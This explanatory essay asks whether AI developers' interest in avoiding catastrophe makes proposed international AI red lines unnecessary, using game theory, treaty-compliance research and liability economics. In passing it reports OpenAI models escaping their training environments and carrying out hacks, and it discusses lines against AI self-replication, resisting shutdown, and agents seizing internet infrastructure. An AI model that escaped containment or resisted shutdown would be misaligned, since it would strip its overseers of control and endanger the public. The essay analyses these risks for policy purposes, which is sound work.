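# Whether AI developers' own interest in avoiding catastrophe makes red lines redundant or self-enforcing

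## AI red lines and the dispute over developers' self-interest

AI red lines are proposed international bans on specific behaviours and uses of artificial intelligence, such as an AI system copying itself without permission or a state letting a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The main campaign for them is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Two civil society organisations, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched it during the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025 and run it. They define a red line as a prohibition on something "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". The signatories urge governments to agree on such lines, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026.

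More than 300 prominent people have signed the call for AI red lines, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. Several signatories work for companies that train the most capable AI models, among them Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jason Clinton, chief information security officer of Anthropic. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, signed as an organisation. If the people who build these systems also want to avoid a catastrophe, a prohibition may require only what they would do anyway. Some company heads think the industry's own incentives are enough, but the campaigners want a treaty.

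### Lines on behaviours and lines on uses

In an FAQ they have since updated, the campaign's organisers divide red lines into those on behaviours, which concern what AI systems can do, and those on uses, which concern what people and organisations may do with them. The FAQ gives ten examples.

| Kind | Subject | What the line would forbid |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Nuclear command | Giving an AI system launch authority or critical command decisions |
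| Use | Autonomous weapons | Weapons that kill without meaningful human control and clear human accountability |
| Use | Mass surveillance | Social scoring and mass surveillance by AI |
| Use | Impersonation | Systems that lead people to believe they are dealing with a human |
| Use | Children's safety | Generating child sexual abuse material; hidden or manipulative interactions with minors |
| Use | Mass persuasion | Manipulating large populations with persuasive skill beyond that of human experts |
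| Behaviour | Cyberattack | Uncontrolled release of AI agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure |
| Behaviour | Weapons of mass destruction | Deploying systems that help people develop such weapons |
| Behaviour | Self-replication | Systems able to copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation |
| Behaviour | Termination | Developing systems that people cannot shut down at once if they lose control of them |

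The organisers do not endorse any particular red line on this list and leave the exact wording to scientists and diplomats. The sorting is also a little loose, since help with a biological weapon is listed among the behaviours even though a person usually has to ask for it.

The distinction between red lines on uses and red lines on behaviours still matters because they bind different parties. A line on uses mostly binds whoever operates the system, which for nuclear command is a state. The developer is a supplier who can refuse. In early 2026, for example, Anthropic refused to remove its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. A line on behaviours binds the developer directly, because what a system can do depends largely on how the developer trains, tests and releases it.

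A developer can also cross a red line on AI behaviours by accident. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* that OpenAI models escaped their training environments in the summer of 2026 and carried out two hacks. This happened even though OpenAI had every reason to prevent it. So developers may cross a line even if they all sincerely want to stay behind it.

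### What scientists and companies had already asked for or promised

Before the campaign, in 2024, Chinese and Western scientists issued a joint statement in Beijing through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between researchers from both sides. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* proposed several lines, including one against systems that replicate or evolve on their own without human oversight. It also asked developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The scientists put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to "convincingly demonstrate that red lines will not be crossed" by means such as rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Under this standard, a company that wants to avoid catastrophe as much as anyone would still have to show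 that its model will not cause one.

At the AI Seoul Summit, also in 2024, leading developers made a milder pledge to set out thresholds at which a severe risk from a model would be "deemed intolerable" unless they had adequately reduced it. Several have since published safety frameworks, policies that state which capabilities call for which safeguards. OpenAI, for instance, commits in its framework to "halt further development" of a model with a critical level of hacking ability until the company has specified good enough safeguards. Each company writes its own framework, and definitions of dangerous capabilities differ between them. The campaign's organisers treat the frameworks as early red lines but say these definitions would need to be harmonised and strengthened.

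### Where the campaign stands in December 2026

The end-of-2026 deadline will almost certainly pass without the agreement that the signatories asked for. The organisers' schedule was more modest than their headline demand. They hoped that states would endorse some initial lines at a summit in India in February 2026, and that a UN meeting in Geneva in July would produce a fuller list. By the end of the year they wanted either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing ministers launching them. Treaty talks would therefore only have been starting in December 2026, and an agreement with working enforcement would have come later.

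Governments moved during the autumn, mostly towards testing and oversight. On 7 September Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, was still calling for states to agree on international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Two weeks later a group of national leaders and ministers published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which appeared on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland. They asked companies for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluation. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI capabilities pass certain thresholds. Passing such a threshold would trigger a meeting rather than a prohibition. Leaders from 21 countries and the European Commission had signed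 by 22 September, but those of the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

France then organised a declaration of its own. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states as signatories on 9 November (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Google and Meta were not on that list, which remains open. The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, and to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. CeSIA, one of the two organisations behind the red lines campaign, told the press that the declaration lacks teeth, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's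 Paris Call* (2026).

On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", a period that runs well past the campaign's deadline. AFP's report, published by The Express Tribune as *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), described international regulation as "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead. The next day Guterres told the Security Council that states should agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

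### Two views of shared interest

The campaign's organisers argue that red lines are feasible because they are the least that states can agree on, and because even rival governments "share a common interest in avoiding disasters that would transcend their borders". They cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, which states negotiated during the Cold War despite deep mistrust.

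The same FAQ nevertheless proposes enforcement at several levels, so it does not treat red lines as self-enforcing. States would sign a binding treaty and write it into national law. National regulators would license advanced AI systems, audit them and impose "severe penalties" for violations. An international technical body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would check compliance independently. The organisers want a treaty partly because, without common rules, companies could move to whichever country is least strict. They argue that governments would sign out of shared interest, but they rely on inspection and punishment to make companies comply. The precedents they cite in support include the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a verification body oversaw the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons.

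Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues instead that every developer already has the "responsibility and incentive" to go no faster than safe training allows. He wrote this on 15 September 2026 in response to a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that companies and countries coordinate a slowdown in AI development. ABC News quoted the post in *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). Zuckerberg argued that companies "have a strong natural incentive to make their models more aligned", meaning more faithful to what their users intend, because people will not want AI agents that ignore their instructions. He added that a company whose model does harm faces "significant liability" under the law. As evidence, he said that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to work on safety and security, and noted, "We didn't call for everyone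 else to do this before we would."

Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, argued much the same on the same day. He said a company that finds its product unsafe should pause and fix it, and otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can". Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that he called the choice between speed and safety a false one. Huang has also said that AI needs no new laws or regulation because safety is fundamentally an engineering problem, according to *扎克伯格加入AI安全论战* (2026) from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网.

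Neither man was discussing red lines, but their reasoning also applies here. If customers and courts already punish carelessness enough, a treaty would forbid only what no sensible company does. The argument from customers is strongest when an agent disobeys its user. It is much weaker when the user is the danger, because someone who wants help with a biological weapon wants an obedient model. In that case, deterrence would have to come mainly from liability. The Muse delay is evidence that a company will sometimes make sacrifices for safety unprompted, but a delay of a few months to one product is little guide to what Meta would give up if a rival were about to pull far ahead.

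Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less confident. Speaking on the same day as Huang, he said that safety and monitoring should come before new capabilities, but he granted that people had reason to worry that competition would prevent companies from working that way, 凤凰网 reported. His concession suggests a second argument against red lines. A sceptic can say that a red line is unnecessary where developers already have an interest in respecting it, and useless where competition rewards crossing it, because a treaty's wording will not stop a company that gains by crossing. The second half of this argument is hard to answer if the treaty has no means of enforcement. It is weaker against what the campaigners propose, since licences and penalties are meant to change what a company gains by crossing.

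### Payoff, best reply and equilibrium

Three terms from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, make the disagreement easier to describe. As an example, two bakers on the same street each decide whether to open on Sundays. The neighbourhood buys the same amount of bread each week either way, so if both close, both get a day off and lose no trade. If only one opens, that baker takes customers from the other. The numbers below show how good each result is for one baker (higher is better).

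| | The other baker closes | The other baker opens |
|---|---|---|
| This baker closes | 3 | 1 |
| This baker opens | 4 | 2 |

Each number is a *payoff*, which is what a result is worth to one party, counting everything that party cares about, including rest as well as money. A *best reply* is the choice that gives a party the highest payoff, given what the other does. Here opening is the best reply whether the rival closes (4 against 3) or opens (2 against 1). An *equilibrium* is a pair of choices in which each is a best reply to the other, so neither party gains by changing course alone. The only equilibrium in this table is for both to open. Both bakers would rather have the free Sunday, since 3 is better than 2, but neither can get it by closing alone, which shows that an equilibrium can be stable and still be bad for everyone in it.

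Now suppose that regular customers resent a baker who breaks a Sunday truce, so that opening alone is worth 2 instead of 4. Each baker then does best by closing if the other closes, and both can rest without anyone to police them. But both opening is still an equilibrium, because closing while the other opens is still worth only 1. The outcome depends on what each baker expects the other to do. Game theorists call the original situation a prisoner's dilemma and the altered one an assurance game.

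For developers, crossing a red line is the equivalent of a baker opening on Sunday. Altman's worry about competition fits either version of the bakers' problem. Zuckerberg's position requires a third set of numbers, in which a careless company loses customers whatever its rivals do, and holding back is always the best choice.

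## Why "redundant" and "self-enforcing" are different claims

Someone who says that developers have every reason to avoid a catastrophe may mean that red lines are redundant, meaning they would change nothing, or that they are self-enforcing, meaning developers would keep them without policing. These claims lead to opposite advice. Negotiating redundant red lines wastes diplomats' time, whereas governments should agree on self-enforcing ones soon, because they would bring benefits without the work of policing them.

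### Poison, driving and speed limits

A rule is redundant if everyone would act the same had it never existed. A ban on drinking poison is an example, since people avoid poison anyway.

A rule is self-enforcing if each party would still follow it without an outside enforcer, out of its own interest, as long as it expects the others to follow it. Where everyone drives on the right, a driver who moves to the left is likely to crash, so hardly anyone needs the threat of a fine to stay on the right. But the rule is not redundant, because everyone driving on the left would also be an equilibrium and would work equally well. Without a rule or a settled custom, two drivers approaching each other would have to guess which side to take.

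A speed limit is not redundant, because many people would drive faster without it. It is also not self-enforcing, because many would drive faster if the limit stayed but there were no cameras to enforce it.

| Rule | If the rule had never existed | If only the police disappeared | Redundant? | Self-enforcing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not drink poison | No change | No change | Yes | Yes |
| Drive on the right | Drivers would have to guess | Almost no change | No | Yes |
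| Keep to the speed limit | Faster driving | Faster driving | No | No |

A rule can be redundant without being self-enforcing, though the table might suggest otherwise, because some other law may already punish the same conduct. Zuckerberg's point about "significant liability" is partly an example. If developers are careful because they fear lawsuits, a red line may add nothing, but only as long as courts keep awarding damages. The argument therefore supports relying on the courts instead of another enforcer.

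### The five premises

The argument from self-interest rests on five premises:

1. Developers lose by a catastrophe.
2. The loss they bear outweighs what they gain by crossing a red line.
3. They believe that crossing is dangerous.
4. They can tell when they are about to cross.
5. None of them gains by crossing while the others hold back.

A red line can be self-enforcing without being redundant. Suppose a developer thinks that crossing the line would add a one-in-ten chance of a disaster that would cost it $50 billion, so the expected cost of crossing is $5 billion. If its rivals hold back, crossing would bring in $4 billion of extra business, so the developer holds back too. If its rivals have already crossed, holding back would lose it $8 billion of business, so it crosses. Developers like this one would each keep to an agreed line if they expected the others to, but without one they could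 easily all do what it would have forbidden.

The claim that red lines are redundant therefore needs a very strong version of premise 2. A developer's loss from crossing a red line has to outweigh its gain even when every rival is crossing, unless developers already trust each other to hold back. The claim that red lines are self-enforcing needs the loss to outweigh the gain only while the others hold back, as premise 5 says. But it also requires each developer to expect the others to hold back, and that expectation is hard to sustain if developers can't see what their rivals are doing.

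Both claims depend on premises 3 and 4. If one developer in the example puts the chance of disaster at one in twenty, it expects to lose only $2.5 billion, so it will cross the red line to gain $4 billion even if every other developer holds back. A developer that cannot tell it is about to cross the line won't compare the expected loss with the gain.

### Needless or powerless

The critics' dilemma, that a red line is needless where developers' interests agree with it and powerless where they conflict, does not cover every case. The best choice for the developer in the example depends on what it expects its rivals to do, so it has no fixed interest in crossing the line or in holding back. An agreed line can change that expectation, and with it the choice, without changing anything else about the developer's situation. Similarly, before there is a rule about which side of the road to use,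 each driver's best choice depends on which side they expect other drivers to use.

Developers also differ in their willingness to cross a red line. Suppose nine would hold back as long as nobody else crosses, and a tenth would cross regardless. A penalty large enough to stop the tenth would also remove the other nine's reason to cross. Counting the developers who already agree with the line would miss this effect.

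A red line with the licences and penalties that the campaign proposes would not be powerless either. The dilemma does hold for an unenforced declaration signed by companies that would each gain by crossing the line regardless of what the others did.

### What a good record of compliance shows

A natural reply to the critics is that states mostly keep their treaties, even though violations usually bring little punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted that record but disputed what follows from it. They compared the reasoning to that of a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She attends 15 concerts in her own district and 15 in a district that made no cuts, hears few mistakes in either, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras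 with less rehearsal time may have switched to easier pieces.

States choose which treaties to join, and they seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect to break. Downs and colleagues therefore measure a treaty by its "depth of cooperation", meaning how much it requires states to change what they would have done without it. A treaty with no depth is redundant in the sense used here, and perfect compliance with it does not show whether states would keep a more demanding one.

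They also modelled why deeper treaties need more enforcement. Two states start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them. As the agreed cut grows, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. In their example, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a cut of 5 percent, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain a cut of only about 37 percent.

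The history of arms control gives Downs and colleagues some support. The first strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze land-based missile launchers at roughly the existing number, and its successor, SALT II, left room for total nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. The Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships between the world wars, was far more ambitious, and its parties broke it repeatedly. Downs and colleagues concede that some later treaties, such as the one that eliminated intermediate-range missiles in Europe, were deep and had little enforcement, but they hesitate to draw much from these because the Soviet system was collapsing and Moscow's goals were changing with it.

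This is awkward for the red lines campaign, because *Global Call for AI Red Lines* defends its lines as the least that states can agree on, and a treaty chosen on that principle is likely to be shallow. How shallow depends on what states would have done without the treaty. Downs and colleagues suggest estimating this either from states' conduct at the time of signing or from the trend before it. A ban on something no AI system can yet do requires no change from current conduct, but it may require a large change from the trend if developers are heading straight for that capability.

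The lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes, who were among the scholars Downs and colleagues were criticising, had already given part of an answer in *On Compliance* (1993). They argue that governments "explore, redefine, and sometimes discover their interests" while preparing and bargaining over a treaty, rather than arriving with fixed interests and signing whatever fits. For example, before the talks on protecting the ozone layer, the US State Department had to clear its position with the departments of Commerce and Energy, the environmental and space agencies, the budget office and several others. If this process changes what a government wants, the finished treaty may look shallow only because the government has already come to want what it requires.

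Chayes and Chayes also argue that a promise changes the consequences of an act. Without the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, a Soviet missile shield would have led to a US military countermove. Building the same shield in breach of the treaty would have led to hostility "across the board" and put all cooperation at risk. So signing a treaty can change a state's interests, another case the critics' dilemma leaves out.

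The argument about discovering interests applies better to states than to developers, because a company that is handed a finished rule has not been through the negotiation. The argument about promises applies to developers more easily, since one that publicly accepts a line and then crosses it has more to explain to its staff, its customers and its regulator than one that never accepted it. How damaging that would be is uncertain, and judging by the tariff model, the damage would have to be large to deter crossing where the gain from it is large. Chayes and Chayes say only that states generally tend to comply, and they call this an assumption that nobody can prove with statistics.

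### When a treaty enforces itself

Economists who study environmental treaties have a precise definition of self-enforcement. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, starts from the fact that no third party can enforce an agreement between states. A treaty then has to be one that its members want to stay in. In the form that *Self-enforcing International Environmental Agreement*, a later study in the same tradition, gives it, a treaty is stable when no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining, taking everyone else's membership as given. With S(n) for what a member gets when there are n members, and O(n) for what an outsider gets, the two conditions are:

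S(n) ≥ O(n − 1) and O(n) ≥ S(n + 1)

A small example shows how little this can guarantee. Suppose each of ten states can hold back from something harmful. A state that holds back loses 5 but gives each of the ten, itself included, a benefit of 2. No state will do this alone, since it would lose 5 to gain 2. Suppose also that outsiders to a treaty never hold back, and that members do so only when they gain from it as a group. With three members, each gets 6 − 5 = 1. If one leaves, the remaining two would each get 4 − 5 = −1 by continuing, so they stop and the leaver gets 0. All three therefore stay. An outsider gets 6 without holding back and would get only 8 − 5 = 3 by joining, so none joins. The treaty is stable with three members, although each state would get 15 if all ten held back.

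Barrett also found, using models, that self-enforcing agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource. His *International Cooperation and the International Commons* adds that cooperation is often hardest where it would do the most good. When the gains from cheating are large, deterrence requires harsh punishment, which usually hurts those who impose it, so the threat is hard to believe. Compliance is also only part of the problem, because a state can escape its obligations by withdrawing or never joining.

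A self-enforcing treaty in Barrett's sense can include penalties, as long as its members are willing to impose them. His main example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The red lines campaign cites it as a precedent. The protocol's members threatened to restrict trade with states that stayed out. Barrett credits this threat with bringing states in, and says a similar, mostly unspoken threat worked when Russia was about to break the rules. Once enough states have joined such a treaty, each of the others prefers to join too.

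Downs and colleagues saw the same treaty, the Montreal Protocol, as close to redundant. They noted that most of the emissions cuts came before ratification, and quoted economists who found that the treaty recorded reductions polluters were already willing to make. The two accounts partly address different questions, one being how much members had to give up and the other how the treaty kept outsiders from undermining it. Anyone who cites Montreal as evidence that shared interest is enough has to account for the treaty's threat to restrict trade with outsiders.

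An AI red lines treaty has to be self-enforcing among states or it will not last, because states have no government above them. Developers do have governments above them, so a government can enforce a red line against a company the way it enforces a speed limit.

### Whether developers can tell where the line is

Chayes and Chayes argue that states often break treaties without deciding to. The wording may be ambiguous, or a government may lack the means to do what it promised. Premise 4, that developers can tell when they are about to cross a red line, assumes that neither problem arises.

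Critics of the campaign object that most of its ten example lines have no clear trigger, and that a red line without one is just another call for regulation. Existing models already give a little help to someone who wants to develop a weapon of mass destruction. Developers either crossed the line against such help some time ago or are nowhere near it, depending on how strictly one reads it. The ability to self-replicate also improves gradually from one model to the next, with no obvious jump at which to draw a line.

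The campaign's defenders answer that a threshold can be arbitrary and still useful. Where no natural threshold exists, they say, governments should agree on one, and a technical body can revise the details as the science improves. *AI Red Lines*, a research agenda from CeSIA, cites civil aviation, where regulators limit catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to about one per billion flight hours. A somewhat different limit could also be justified. Nuclear regulation also uses numerical limits on accident risk.

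The defenders are right about arbitrariness. The choice of which side of the road to drive on is arbitrary too, as is a speed limit of 50 instead of 55. But drivers can see which side they are on and check their speed on a speedometer, and aircraft engineers can estimate how often parts fail from test results and long service records. Nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes, and the CeSIA agenda itself describes the best current risk modelling as bad.

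The agenda quotes two developers' thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, both much more definite than the campaign's examples. OpenAI's would be crossed if a model could do the work of a superhuman research scientist, or if it produced a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's applied when one year's growth in effective training compute (roughly, computing power adjusted for better algorithms) matched two average years between 2018 and early 2024, or about a thousandfold increase. But a developer relying on OpenAI's measure of pace would not learn that it had crossed the threshold until months later, and the two companies could reach different verdicts on the same model.

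Early in 2026, Anthropic had trouble determining whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a lower threshold. The model did so well on most of the automated tests of research ability that they could no longer rule this out. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, asking whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. Five at first thought that it already could or probably would. Anthropic contacted all five, found that they had misread the threshold or become more doubtful on reflection, and reported that none of the 16 believed the model would meet it. Anthropic doesn't mention following up with the 11 who had said no. The conclusion may well have been correct, but following up with only those five could reduce the number of yes answers, not increase it.

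Uncertainty about a threshold can also weaken the incentive to respect it. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* explains that when everyone knows where a catastrophe begins, a large polluter that expects enough others to cut emissions has reason to cut its own, because its cuts may be what prevents the disaster. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg showed that uncertainty about the threshold can turn this back into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose ten parties would each lose 50 in a catastrophe, and each would give up 10 by holding back. If they know that all ten must hold back, and nine do, the tenth gives up 10 to save 50. If instead each party's restraint lowers the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points, a party that holds back gives up 10 to save 5 on average. Each party does better by not holding back, even though they would all be better off if everyone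 did.

Laboratory experiments support this. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, groups of players can usually coordinate to stay on the safe side of a threshold if they know where it is, but if they don't, they fail to coordinate and catastrophe is nearly certain. Players still cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none at all, so a vague warning has some value. The games were played for small sums, and it is unclear how far the results apply to a handful of large companies.

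One solution is to draw the line at something inspectors can see. Downs and colleagues describe how governments did this for oil pollution. From 1954 they limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but few people were watching there, and tankers discharged several times the legal limit. In 1978 governments began to require separate ballast tanks instead. Inspectors could check for the tanks in port, and detaining a ship cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect, even though the tanks were expensive and took up cargo space. The AI equivalent might be a limit on the size of training runs, or a shutdown test that a system must pass before release.

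However, a line drawn at something visible, and early enough to leave a margin of safety, also forbids a good deal of harmless work. The CeSIA agenda says that useful lines must come before the point of no return, but also that banning models at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would probably have been a mistake. A developer gives up more by respecting a line with a wider margin, so making a line easier to recognise can also make it more tempting to cross.

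## What developers would lose and what everyone else would lose

A developer can want to avoid a catastrophe and still run a far larger risk of one than other people would accept, because those people would suffer most of the damage. The developer's own share of the damage is its private loss, and the total damage to everyone, including the developer, is the social loss. Premise 1 of the argument from self-interest, that developers would lose from a catastrophe, requires only some private loss. Premise 2 is much harder to satisfy because it requires a private loss large enough to outweigh the gain from crossing a red line.

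### A $1 trillion company and a $50 trillion disaster

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion would gain $100 billion by crossing a red line, with a 5 percent risk of causing a disaster that costs the world $50 trillion. The company cannot lose more than it is worth, whether through lawsuits, fines or lost customers, and limited liability protects its shareholders' other assets. Its expected loss is therefore at most 5 percent of $1 trillion, or $50 billion, which is less than the gain, so it crosses the line. Society's expected loss is 5 percent of $50 trillion, or $2.5 trillion, which is 25 times what the company gains.

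| | The developer | Everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the disaster happens | $1 trillion | $50 trillion |
| Expected loss at a 5 percent risk | $50 billion | $2.5 trillion |
| Highest risk worth taking for $100 billion | 10 percent | 0.2 percent |

This company cares about avoiding disaster, since it would hold back if the risk were 11 percent. But at any risk between 0.2 and 10 percent, it gains by crossing while the world loses. In that range, a red line with a large enough penalty would change what the company does.

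The example leaves out benefits that a developer creates for other people and cannot charge for. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and much of that benefit would go to patients. If crossing the line were worth more than $2.5 trillion to everyone together, society would want it crossed too, and a developer could in principle be too cautious. Restraint would usually delay such benefits rather than cancel them, but some patients would die during the delay. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The argument is also much weaker for some red lines than for others. For example, it is hard to name a large public benefit that depends on letting a model help people build biological weapons.

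### Damages that a company cannot pay

Zuckerberg appeals to "significant liability," but liability deters a party less if it cannot pay all the damages it would owe. Lawyers and economists call such a party judgment-proof. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, pointed out that someone with assets of $30,000 will treat a possible liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. His corporate example is an electric utility that may build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage because it has only $100 million in assets to lose.

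Shavell distinguished two effects. A judgment-proof company may take up an activity that is too dangerous to be worth doing, and it may also take too little care while doing it. In his model, *x* is the cost of care, *p(x)* is the probability of an accident, which falls as care increases, and *L* is the loss if an accident happens. The best level of care for society minimises

x + p(x)L

Under strict liability, a company has to pay for any accident it causes, careful or not. If it has assets *y* smaller than *L*, and cares only about its average result, it minimises

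x + p(x)y

Its care therefore depends on its own wealth instead of the damage it could do.

Suppose the $1 trillion developer could buy two safety measures, each of which costs $20 billion and halves whatever risk remains. The first cuts the risk from 5 to 2.5 percent and saves the company $25 billion in expected losses, so the company buys it. The second cuts the risk to 1.25 percent and saves the company only $12.5 billion, so the company declines it, although it would save society $625 billion. The company has spent $20 billion on safety and still takes too little care. A delay like the one Meta described for its Muse agent could therefore happen whether or not the developer's incentives are adequate.

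A negligence rule, under which a company pays only if it failed to take proper care, works better in the model. Suppose damages are all that the developer stands to lose, and courts treat both measures as proper care. If it buys both, it spends $40 billion and owes nothing. If it buys only the first, it spends $20 billion and expects to pay $25 billion in damages, so it now prefers to buy both. But a court would have to know what proper care is, and for the most advanced AI there is little safety record to judge by. The rule also does nothing about the first of Shavell's effects. Even with both measures in place, the remaining 1.25 percent risk costs society $625 billion on average, for a gain of $100 billion, and the company goes ahead because it is no longer liable.

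Compulsory insurance could correct this. An insurer charging a fair price would want $2.5 trillion to cover the original 5 percent risk in full, so the developer would drop the plan. The developer would not buy this cover voluntarily, because 98 percent of the premium would go toward losses it would not otherwise have to pay for. Shavell warned that compulsory insurance can also make companies less careful if insurers can't observe their behavior. AI developers may not find an insurer at all. In October 2026 Anthropic filed its S-1, the document a US company submits before selling shares to the public. The filing acknowledged that a catastrophic incident could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

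Shavell's other remedies include criminal penalties, extending liability to related parties such as parent companies, and regulating safety directly. Companies may respond to liability by moving their assets. As the United States prepared to lift the limits on liability for oil spills in 1990, shippers and cargo owners began looking for ways to reduce their exposure. Direct regulation avoids that problem, but Shavell noted that a company that follows the safety rules does not pay for the accidents that still happen, so it may take up an activity that is too dangerous. A red line addresses this by prohibiting the activity itself, as long as regulators know where to draw it.

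### Losses that come later

A new model can bring in money within weeks, while a disaster may take years to arrive. If a company's owners discount the future at 10 percent a year, an expected loss of $50 billion ten years from now counts as about $19 billion today. An executive who expects to leave in three years may give it even less weight.

Stock markets partly correct for this. If buyers expect trouble in ten years, they will pay less for the shares now, which hurts the present owners. But buyers care about how much value the shares will lose, which is still a private loss. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told prospective investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Chakravorti (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the company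 had little to say about the risks to everyone else. The criticism is slightly harsh, since the document’s purpose is to tell investors what they could lose, but it fairly describes which losses a listed company has to account for.

Developers also differ in how far ahead they look. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a special class of share will let Anthropic's founders largely run the company indefinitely. Founders who expect to stay for decades have more reason than hired managers to worry about a loss ten years away, but looking further ahead does not increase the most the company can lose.

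### Executives who would die too

One objection is that a company's market value understates what its leaders would lose if AI killed everyone. They and their families would die too, and no corporate structure would protect them.

AI developers continue despite knowing the danger. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) recalls that Altman described the worst case as "lights out for all of us" and that Amodei put the risk at 10 to 25 percent. Both signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, as did Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind. Häggström suggests four reasons why they carry on: they think someone else will build advanced AI if they don't, each company thinks the world is better off if it succeeds first, their staff are confident of solving the safety problem in time, and the market rewards short-term results.

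Häggström also describes a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, at a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver would die too, but that is no reason for the passengers to leave the decision to the driver. Like the driver, an AI executive shares the risk of death with everyone else, but the executive stands to gain far more money, power and reputation than they do.

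People also disagree about how much risk is acceptable, even when everyone would share the reward. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept up to a 2 percent chance of human extinction from continued AI development, because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström replies that a developer could apply such a limit separately to each new model. At 2 percent per release, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. An executive with Aaronson's tolerance could in good conscience release a model that most people would want to stop.

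The fear of death does even less to deter disasters that fall short of extinction. If a pandemic killed a million people at random, any given executive would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of dying. In September 2026 Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Such an attack would probably leave every executive alive, though it could bankrupt the company responsible. Even Anthropic, one of the richest developers, had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz.

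Sceptics about extinction expect these lesser disasters. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, thinks developers have no idea how to build an AI that could wipe out humanity, but expects their present conduct to cause "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". If he is right, the disasters that matter would hardly threaten the executives' own survival.

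### Who gains by crossing each line

How well self-interest keeps someone from crossing a red line also depends on why they would cross it. A terrorist acts out of malice and wants the harm itself. A company or a state may accept the risk of harm for profit or advantage. Others cross by accident. The table gives the most likely case for each of the main red lines the campaign has proposed, and it lists self-improvement separately from self-replication.

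| Red line | Who could gain by crossing | Likeliest reason for crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command | A state that fears it would respond too slowly to an attack | Military advantage |
| Autonomous weapons | Armed forces and their suppliers | Military advantage, profit |
| Mass surveillance | Governments and their suppliers | Political control, profit |
| Impersonation | Fraudsters; companies selling artificial companions or sales calls | Profit, malice |
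| Large-scale persuasion | Political campaigns, states, advertisers | Political advantage, profit |
| Cyberattack | Criminals and hostile states | Malice, accident |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Terrorists and some states | Malice |
| Self-replication | Almost nobody | Accident |
| Self-improvement | Developers | Profit |
| Loss of the ability to shut down | Almost nobody directly | Accident, neglect |

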